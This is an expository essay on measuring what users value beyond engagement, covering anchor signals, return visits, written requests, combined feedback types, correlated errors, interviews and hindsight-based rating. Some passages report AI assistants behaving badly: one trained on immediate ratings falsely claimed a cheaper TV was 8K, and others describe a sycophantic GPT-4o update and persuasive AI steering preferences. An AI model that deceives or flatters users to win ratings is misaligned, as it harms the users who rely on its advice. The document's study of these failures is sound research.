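*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses one rare, deliberate action to determine what the other behaviours mean, instead of choosing a weight for each. It assumes that each recommendation either has value for the user or doesn't. Logs don't record this value, but every behaviour is some evidence of it, so the method estimates the probability that a user valued an item given everything she did with it.

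The deliberate action is called the anchor. The researchers applied the method to Twitter's notifications about tweets, using three days of data from millions of users. They chose the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the anchor gives meaning to the other behaviours. Suppose that half of all notifications have no value to the user, and that users press the button on 2% of notifications. All the presses fall on the worthless half, so users press it on 4% of worthless notifications. Among notifications that received a reply, suppose they press it on only 0.4%. If worthless notifications draw presses at the same 4% rate whether or not the user replied, then

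share of replied-to notifications that were worthless = 0.4% / 4% = 10%

A reply therefore implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification, and nobody had to choose a weight for replies.

The full method assumes that the anchor depends on value whatever else the user did, that it does not cause any of the other behaviours, and that a press means the same thing whatever led the user to it. The developer must also specify which behaviours affect others. This proved crucial because people often open a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. A model that ignored this link treated clicking as a sign of dislike.

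| Behaviour | Chance of value if all behaviours are unrelated apart from value | With required steps included, such as clicking before replying | With the link from clicking and opening to the button added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0% | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Watched the video | 0% | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 0% | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| Replied | 35.8% | 57.0% | 93.2% |
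| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0% | 24.5% | 94.8% |

The starting assumption was a 50% chance of value, so the middle version treated almost every behaviour as evidence against value. The final version could also learn from combinations of behaviours. A long stay in the app implied a 90.6% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from her phone's home screen, but only 64.1% if she had clicked it inside the app, where she might have stayed for other reasons. An ordinary weighted sum would give the long stay the same weight in both cases.

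Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its estimates looked sensible, such as whether a reply counted for more than a click. They also recommend comparing such estimates with survey answers, but did not report doing so. To estimate how clicking depends on value, they had to make the strong assumption that notifications sent at random had no value for anyone and that half of those chosen by the algorithm were valuable. They warn that this method is rough, because an algorithm tuned to attract clicks will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

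A biased anchor does limited harm if the bias is the same everywhere. Suppose a fifth of the presses are on notifications that users valued, perhaps because those users had received too many that day. In the simplified version, this would shift every estimate but leave the order of the behaviours unchanged, because a behaviour that goes with fewer presses would still be estimated as a better sign of value.

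An uneven bias can be much worse. Suppose half of the gossip videos people watch to the end are worthless to them, but absorbed viewers press the button after only 0.4% of these worthless videos instead of 4%. Presses then follow 0.2% of all the gossip videos watched to the end. The method divides this by 4% and estimates that only 5% were worthless, when the true figure is 50%. It would therefore promote the content that best keeps people from pressing the button. The developer could fix this by modelling how absorption affects presses, but would need other evidence of the effect.

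Positive anchors also have problems. For example, people marked tweets as favourites to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely, as well as to show approval.

### Inferring value from return visits

Few people press such buttons, whereas every user either comes back or doesn't. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate two reasons for coming back. They borrow the impulsive system 1 and the forward-looking system 2 from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and assume that a visit which only satisfied an impulse stops drawing the user back sooner than a visit that was worth her time. Her rate of visits at any moment is

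rate = *μ* + Σ [ *a*₁ × *β*₁ × exp(−*β*₁*s*) + *a*₂ × *β*₂ × exp(−*β*₂*s*) ]

The sum runs over her past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. Here *μ* is the rate at which she would visit anyway, *a*₁ is the number of extra visits that a past visit triggers through impulse, and *a*₂ is the number it triggers through lasting value. The decay rates *β*₁ and *β*₂ are unrelated to the rationality parameter, and *β*₁ is larger because the effect of impulse fades faster. Both *a*₁ and *a*₂ depend on how well the content she saw during the visit matches her impulsive and considered tastes.

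Suppose a moreish visit and a useful visit each trigger 0.5 extra visits on average. The moreish visit has *a*₁ = 0.4 and *a*₂ = 0.1, and the useful visit has *a*₁ = 0.1 and *a*₂ = 0.4. If *β*₁ = 4 and *β*₂ = 1, with time measured in days, the extra visits arrive as follows.

| Past visit | Extra visits in the first 6 hours | In the next 18 hours | After the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreish | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
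| Useful | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A platform can estimate both sets of tastes from when people return and what they saw last time, and then rank items by the considered tastes alone. Counting only total returns wouldn't distinguish these visits.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both sets if the model is right. The proof also requires that the user has seen a wide enough variety of content and that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds, however, constantly adapt to recent visits.

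All their tests used data simulated from the same model. In these tests, ranking by the estimated considered tastes gave users the highest value available. Ranking by a mixture of both tastes, which stood in for engagement, gave them little more than half as much, even when impulse and value conflicted only slightly. These estimates can require a great deal of data. One test used about a million simulated visits by a single user, which would take 280 years at ten visits a day. A platform would have to pool data from many users, which the researchers suggest doing when it believes those users behave alike.

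Habit is a bigger problem for the approach. The experiments that paid people to cut down on social media suggest that past use affects later use for some time. In the simulations, the estimates of users' tastes had very large errors when impulse and value faded at the same speed. If a habit outlasts the benefit of a visit, the result could be even worse, because the method treats whichever effect fades more slowly as value. It would then identify habit-forming content as what the user wants on reflection and recommend more of it. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. They still expect return visits to generally be a better guide than engagement, and cite evidence that people tend to stay with services that are useful to them.

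Some platforms treat habits as a goal. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) write in *Impatient Bandits* that social platforms may want to encourage habitual engagement over weeks or months. In a later paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, Maystre and colleagues (2025) describe an audio recommender that predicts on how many of the next 60 days a user will return to a particular podcast, album or playlist. They hypothesise that recommendations lead to long-term satisfaction by helping people form such habits. This is plausible for a podcast that someone looks forward to every week, but 60 days of returns would look the same for a listener who wishes she could stop, so the measure can't test whether habit leads to satisfaction.

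Return visits can also understate how much an assistant helped. Someone who gets a clear answer about her tax return may have no reason to come back until next year, and a job seeker who finds work will stop looking at vacancies. An assistant trained on return visits would get little reward for solving either problem.

### Balancing a written request against past behaviour

Users who want something different from what their history suggests could simply say so. CTRL-Rec adds a written request, such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives", to the usual score:

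score = usual score + *w* × predicted match with the request

The difficulty is computing the match. A language model could judge whether each item fits the request, but a platform with millions of items can't run it on all of them every time someone types a sentence. The method therefore works in four steps:

1. Before launch, one language model writes many requests of the kind users might make, and another scores how well various items fit them.
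2. The developers train two smaller models on these scores. One turns a request into a list of numbers and the other does the same for an item, so that multiplying the lists together and adding up the results gives roughly the score the language model would have given.
3. The platform computes the lists for all items in advance.
4. When a user types a request, the platform computes one new list and compares it with the stored ones.

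Because this takes so little computation, a request can help decide which items the platform considers, not just the order of a few it has already picked. Carroll and colleagues trained their version on 220,000 simulated judgments about films. Adding the raw scores for past behaviour and for the request worked poorly, probably because the two were spread very differently between 0 and 1. They got better results by ranking all films once by past behaviour and once by the request, then combining each film's two positions.

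In a simulation, a language model playing the user tried to turn one person's recommendations into another's. It could use filters for genre and decade, either alone or with up to three written requests. When the two people's recommendations were similar at the start, adding requests closed about 30% of the gap that filters alone had left, and when they were very different, it closed up to about 45%.

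The researchers then tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a website where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films using only filters and eight minutes using both filters and written requests, in varying order. The recommendations started from the participant's own ratings.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
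| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |

Participants asked for things that no genre filter covers, such as films to enjoy with a partner or films with the same feel as a favourite. One kept her request vague because she didn't want to get exactly what she asked for. Her past ratings could help fill in what she left out, which is a good reason to combine ratings with requests.

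The study offers encouraging evidence that users can control their recommendations through requests, but less evidence about how to balance those requests against past behaviour. The researchers set *w* to 0.995, which seems to be the request's share of a total weight of 1. If so, a film had to rank 199 places higher by past behaviour to make up for ranking one place lower by request. The catalogue held about 87,000 films, so past behaviour could still decide between films that fitted the request about equally well, but it would rarely overrule the request. A company might choose a much lower weight for a live feed.

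The study's 19 participants are also too few to rule out a moderate fall in interest. They were film enthusiasts, and nobody checked whether they later watched or enjoyed the films. The DVD rental records give some reason for caution, since customers took longer to return the worthy films they ordered. A system that follows written requests closely may fill a list with films that a user likes the idea of watching.

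A weighted sum also suits strict rules less well than other requests. If someone writes "Never recommend me war movies", a war film with a high enough score from past behaviour could still appear. Carroll and colleagues mention filtering out items below a threshold as an alternative, which would suit such rules better.

### Combining types of feedback to train a reward model

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have tested combinations more systematically, because they can simulate a person whose true preferences they know. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and driving tasks:

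- ratings of a short stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two stretches
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections that improve on what the agent did
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups

The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback, and an agent on each reward model. Agents generally did best with descriptions or with comparisons between groups of situations, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice for RLHF, had no general advantage. When errors were added to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. But people may find such descriptions hard to give, since the simulation produced them by sorting thousands of situations into groups and averaging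 the true reward in each.

Metz and colleagues then averaged the six reward models, and in another version gave more weight to the more certain models. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single feedback type and clearly beat the average performance of the six types used individually. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Combining types can therefore help a developer who doesn't know in advance which one will work best, but it didn't do so reliably. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

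A reward model's accuracy also didn't reliably predict how well the agent would perform. In one task the reward models closely matched the true reward but the agent did badly, and in another the match was weak but the agent came close to expert performance. An extra source of data that makes a reward model more accurate therefore may not improve the agent's behaviour.

Larian and colleagues combined different types of feedback from multiple environments. Because feedback from a single environment can leave a preference undetermined, they built a teaching method that looks for complementary environments and questions. It first picks the layouts that can rule out the most remaining reward functions, then picks the most informative feedback within them. They tested the method on two kinds of grid world, each with 50 layouts, and held out 10 of the 50 to check whether the learned preferences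 carried over to new layouts.

In the simpler grid world, each type of feedback alone led to perfect behaviour on the new layouts when the method chose the questions, so adding a second type could not improve the result. In the grid world with lava, single types and mixtures both came close to perfect. When questions were chosen at random with the same budget, every single type left clear errors. How the questions were chosen therefore mattered more than whether types of feedback were mixed. In the lava world, the method needed an average of 5.5 layouts with demonstrations, 7.5 with comparisons and 12 when the only feedback was switching the robot off.

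The most useful type of feedback also depended on the task. With random questions in the lava world, the robot learned more from being switched off than from comparisons of two routes. The simulated person switched it off just before it entered the lava, whereas two random routes seldom differed in how much lava they crossed. But the simulated person knew the true reward and never made a mistake, so these results show how to fill gaps in the data but not how to correct a biased source.

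A person's choice of feedback type can be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated someone who could either correct a robot's route or switch the robot off. A model that accounted for her choice between the two ruled out more reward functions than a model that used only the feedback she gave. Something similar may hold for assistants, since a user who writes a paragraph complaining when she could have pressed thumbs-down probably cares more about the problem, or thinks the assistant can fix it.

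### Why another source may not help

Jeon and colleagues multiply the signals' probabilities, which treats each signal as independent evidence and can make a system far too confident. Suppose a long visit, a thumbs-up and a survey answer would each, taken alone, imply a 73% chance that a user prefers a flattering assistant to a frank one. Treated as independent, they together imply a 95% chance. But if all three resulted from the same moment when the user felt pleased with herself, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the right figure is still 73%.

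Averaging has the same weakness. Suppose each source measures the value of an answer on a scale from 0 to 100, with a typical error of 15 points. If *k* is the number of sources and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

15 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

| Number of sources | Errors unrelated (*ρ* = 0) | Errors partly shared (*ρ* = 0.5) | Errors identical (*ρ* = 1) |
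|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 15 |
| 16 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 15 |

With unrelated errors, four sources halve the error. With half-shared errors, even an unlimited number of sources would leave 10.6 points.

The data sources that platforms and assistants commonly combine are likely to share errors. Predicted survey answers depend partly on engagement data, and a rating given straight after an assistant's reply reflects the same mood as the user's decision to keep chatting. In OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, users' preferences and their return visits seemed to confirm each other.

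Suppose a frank answer is really worth 60 points and a flattering one 50, and three immediate measures all overrate the flattering answer by 15. Their average favours the flattering answer, 65 to 60. If an unbiased survey sent a week later is added and all four sources count equally, the flattering answer still scores higher, 61.25 to 60. The frank answer scores higher only if the later survey gets more than a third of the total weight.

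Standard statistical practice could easily give the later survey less weight than the other three measures. Few people answer a survey after a week, so its results would be noisy, and the usual rule is to give noisy sources less weight. That rule makes sense when the errors are random, but here it would favour the three measures that are precise and wrong. Because those three agree with one another, the later survey would also look like the outlier.

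## Methods that ask users to correct, reflect or judge later

Changing how much weight each data source gets does little about an error that all the sources share. Developers can instead try to collect better data by letting users correct what a system has inferred about them, asking more useful questions, or waiting to ask for users' judgments until they know how things turned out. These methods all take more effort from the user than a click.

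### Showing users what a system has inferred

Two films differ in hundreds of ways, so a choice between them reveals little about why someone made it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that she likes names near the start of the alphabet. An ordinary preference model lacks this common sense and may attribute the choice to any feature on which the options differ.

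Their method gets the common sense from a language model. Before any user takes part, the model lists reasons why someone might prefer each film in a pair, and does this for many pairs. It condenses these reasons into ten named qualities, such as emotional depth, and rates which films have more of each. Users then choose between two films at a time. After each choice, they see a statement about each of the three qualities on which the films differ most.

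Suppose a user picks *The Color Purple*, a drama, over *Meet the Spartans*, a spoof. She enjoys comedies but not this one, and she doesn't care whether films are historically accurate. The values in the table are invented.

| Statement on the screen | Value | Her correction | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| You love emotional depth | +2 | None | +2 |
| You prefer to skip humour | −2 | You like humour | +1 |
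| You like historical authenticity | +1 | You are indifferent to it | 0 |

In a simpler version, she can only keep a statement or remove it, and removing it sets the value to 0.

The system averages the values for each quality over all the choices in which that quality appeared. If humour also came up in three other choices, with values of +1, 0 and +2, her correction raises its average from 0.25 to 1. The averages, rescaled to match estimates based on choices alone, serve as a prior, meaning a starting estimate that her choices can still override. The system then finds the weights that minimise

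misfit to her choices + (λ/2) × Σ *w*ₖ² + (μ/2) × Σ (*w*ₖ − *m*ₖ)²

where *w*ₖ is the weight she gives to quality *k* and *m*ₖ is its rescaled average. A larger λ keeps all the weights small, and a larger μ makes her corrections count for more.

The researchers tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each choice from the other 19. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

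| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named qualities instead of ten random combinations of features | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding users' decisions to keep or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 (no clear effect) |
| Adding users' choices among five levels, from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named qualities helped most, and they require no extra effort from users. The gains from corrections also depended on a good value of μ, which the researchers chose afterwards using other participants' data. With the values they had set before the experiment, only one of the four gains was clear, a 1.8-point gain for keeping or removing statements about dilemmas. Corrections were most useful when the system had seen few choices.

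In every version, participants preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even in the one where corrections did not improve predictions. Perhaps these profiles included something true that people's next film choices didn't show, such as a wish to watch fewer action films. Or people may have liked seeing their own answers again.

Each statement also comes with a suggested answer, and people often leave defaults unchanged. Someone who repeatedly reads that she values tradition might start to choose accordingly. The statements she left uncorrected would then predict her later choices well, even if those statements were wrong when she first read them.

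Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 named qualities for assistants' answers, including conciseness and depth, but did not test user corrections to them. These qualities captured only 6% of the variation among answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. Named qualities may therefore miss much of what makes someone prefer one answer to another.

### Interviews by language models

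Many people find it hard to describe their preferences in writing, and a few good questions might help. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). Their 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some described their preferences in writing, some labelled examples, and the rest answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no or about invented cases, such as stealing from a large company that wouldn't notice. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

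Interviews led to better predictions than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. Without questions, people can describe their preferences inaccurately. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

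Longer interviews are not necessarily more informative. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour. It asked ten main questions about areas of their psychology, followed by three to five questions tailored to their answers. Participants then responded to 25 dilemmas with no right answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

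| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 39.2% |
| The most common response among other participants | 40.7% |
| The ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

The study was large enough to rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points over knowing nothing. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than four standard ones among the 26 people who answered both kinds.

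To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that would have distinguished the participant's choice from the alternatives. For example, someone who says she values loyalty has not said whether she would report a friend for cheating. GPT-4's questions in the 2023 study were about the decisions it had to predict, which is probably why five minutes were enough.

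Su and colleagues recommend asking about specific trade-offs and past behaviour. Their four standard questions partly did this but didn't help, so useful questions may have to be very close to the real decision, and then it may be simpler to let the user decide. Interviews may still be good at revealing attitudes. The researchers cite earlier work in which a model reproduced people's survey answers fairly well from two-hour interviews.

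The weakness probably doesn't come from using an AI interviewer. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), people typed equally relevant answers to AI and human interviewers. Answers to humans were slightly more specific (3.8 out of 5, against 3.6), but the difference could be due to chance. *AInterviewer* (2026) reports that AI-led interviews collected more text overall because the AI wrote its questions faster.

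### Questions that prompt reflection

Some interviews aim to help people form a preference as well as report one. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, developed a procedure for teaching an AI system what one person means by a word such as "respectful":

1. The participant watches several varied examples of an agent picking apples in a simple farming game. She says whether each is respectful, and why.
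2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others. It might guess that she objects to the agent taking apples from other farmers' orchards, and suggest that she consider whether it clears up rubbish. She says whether each feature matters, and can change her mind.
3. The model asks her about the example it is least sure of. Its uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful", so 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1.
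4. The model judges new cases with the whole conversation in its prompt.

The researchers tested this with 21 people in the farming game and nine who judged what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid harming someone. Accuracy was 9–12% higher than with a similar method without the reflective dialogue. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites consumer research in which people also reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them.

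Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue brought out values they already held or gave them new ones. Suppose the model suggests rubbish collection as a criterion, and a participant who had never thought about it starts judging the agent by it. The transcript will then predict her labels better, whether or not the suggestion fitted what she already valued.

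Participants in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) said that an AI interview gave them a clearer understanding of their taste in images. Their impressions can't settle whether the interview also changed that taste, because people can misjudge what shaped their preferences. Li and colleagues compared people GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had written descriptions of their preferences, and found no overall shift in their answers to the test cases. This is reassuring about short, neutral interviews, but the comparison would miss changes that went in different directions and cancelled out.

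### Changing the question to suit the model

Developers can also reword a question to suit their model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did in their driving game. The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" They changed it to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for a model that adds up points, and to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for a model based on how good the driver's decisions are. Each group had only nine people, and only the outcomes question clearly changed participants' answers.

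Rewording a question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random exits, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the car ended up. The wording did not clearly have this effect, but it made answers fit the model of good decisions better.

A better fit between people's choices and the rule they were taught doesn't always improve what a system learns. Systems trained on the choices of ten people who had learned to count points drove relatively badly, even though those choices fitted the points rule. People who learned to compare each drive with the best possible play seem to have found the lessons tiring. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points, which may explain why their training didn't carry over to a second game.

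Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is plausible in a game with a fixed scoring system. But life decisions have no such system, so a developer who rewords a question for an assistant's users can't check whether their new choices are closer to what the users want. Asking "Which answer will help you more a month from now?" might bring users' choices closer to their considered interests, but it also requires them to make a prediction, which a persuasive answer can distort.

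### Rating after the outcome

Raters don't have to predict the outcome if they already know it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, train assistants on ratings that people or models give after seeing a simulated outcome. They call this hindsight simulation, and tested it mainly on shopping advice:

1. A language model plays a customer who needs a particular feature at the lowest price. She questions a shopping assistant, which can see product details that she can't.
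2. She decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the product has the feature.
4. She compares the service with another assistant's, now that she knows the outcomes.
5. The researchers train the assistant on many such comparisons.

In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing gave no resolution. An assistant trained on immediate comparisons told her that B was 8K, and she bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

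The researchers scored each purchase by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with simulated customers, whose ratings run from −1 to 1.

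| Training | Average rating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes from a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with assistants based on a newer Llama model. Participants rated the service twice, once before and once after buyers learned whether their product had the required feature.

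| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. Real people gave the second ratings after seeing an outcome, but the outcome was simulated and arrived within minutes. The researchers also told participants which feature they needed, so nobody had to work out what they wanted.

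Hindsight simulation can work with an imperfect simulator because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. That explains why even the assistant's own small model produced useful outcomes. But errors in the simulator can still bias what the assistant learns. Predicting how someone's life will go if she turns down a job is far harder than looking up whether a television is 8K. If the simulator overestimates how well career changes turn out, the assistant will learn to recommend them too often.

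How much of the outcome raters see also matters. In another example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained with hindsight told her that only a $950 model had them, and didn't mention a suitable one at $770. The simulation showed customers only whether the product they bought met their needs, so she had no reason to be dissatisfied. Her purchase scored 0.81, which is $770 divided by the $950 she paid.

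Some consequences take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* further steps can distort the comparison between two policies for the assistant by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If each week is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total can be as high as 10. A rating based on the first week alone could misjudge the difference between two assistants by up to 9, compared with about 1.1 after 21 weeks.

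Developers can also wait for real outcomes. Cursor already trains its coding model on signals that arrive after the programmer has accepted an edit, and Claude users who came back regretting a message gave low ratings. For advice, a developer could ask users a week later whether it had helped. If 2% replied, the developer would have to ask about 250,000 users of each version to get the roughly 5,000 replies per version needed to detect a difference of two percentage points. A large company could manage this, but the people who reply might differ from those who don't.

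Users giving delayed ratings may also blame the assistant for good advice that turned out badly through bad luck. A simulator can reduce this problem by generating many possible outcomes for the same decision. Neither delayed ratings nor simulation works well if the user never discovers the truth, as happened with some of the Claude users.

### Effort, privacy and influence

Users may not think these methods are worth their time. Suppose a five-minute interview cuts a feed's bad recommendations from 30% to 25%, and each bad one wastes two minutes. The interview saves an average of 0.1 minutes per recommendation, so it takes 50 recommendations to save the five minutes spent on it. That may be worthwhile for a daily user, but few people use the controls that feeds already offer. Corrections would probably come mainly from the most committed users unless the product asked for them at a convenient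 moment.

Interviews also collect sensitive information. Li and colleagues warn that even a little information about someone can sometimes reveal a lot about their other characteristics. The tailored questions in the one-hour interviews raised the model's accuracy at guessing people's Myers-Briggs personality type from 33% to 54%, but didn't improve its predictions of their decisions. A company could therefore end up with a detailed personal profile that doesn't help it serve the user.

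The questions can push people towards particular answers. For example, "Do you want to spend less time on celebrity gossip?" encourages people to say yes. A model that suggests what someone might value can also promote whatever its developer prefers. Li and colleagues also mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too much. An AI that has just asked someone about their life may be especially persuasive, because it can fit its arguments to their answers.

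*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) uses a design that can measure this kind of influence. Participants answered questions about themselves and ranked a set of companies, then talked to an AI that argued for an assigned ranking. The researchers repeated the measurements after the conversation. They also varied whether the AI adapted its style and arguments to each person.

Researchers could test reflective dialogue in a similar way by randomly varying which features the AI suggests, such as rubbish collection to one group and sharing to another. If each group then judges the farming agent by the feature it heard about, the suggestions are shaping people's standards. This wouldn't necessarily be bad, since people also learn what they care about from friends who raise something they had overlooked. A follow-up could present each group with the other group's suggestion and ask again some weeks later.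 If the groups then agreed, the dialogue would probably have helped them think. If each group still judged the agent by the feature the AI suggested first, a developer would have little reason to treat those views as the users' considered interests.
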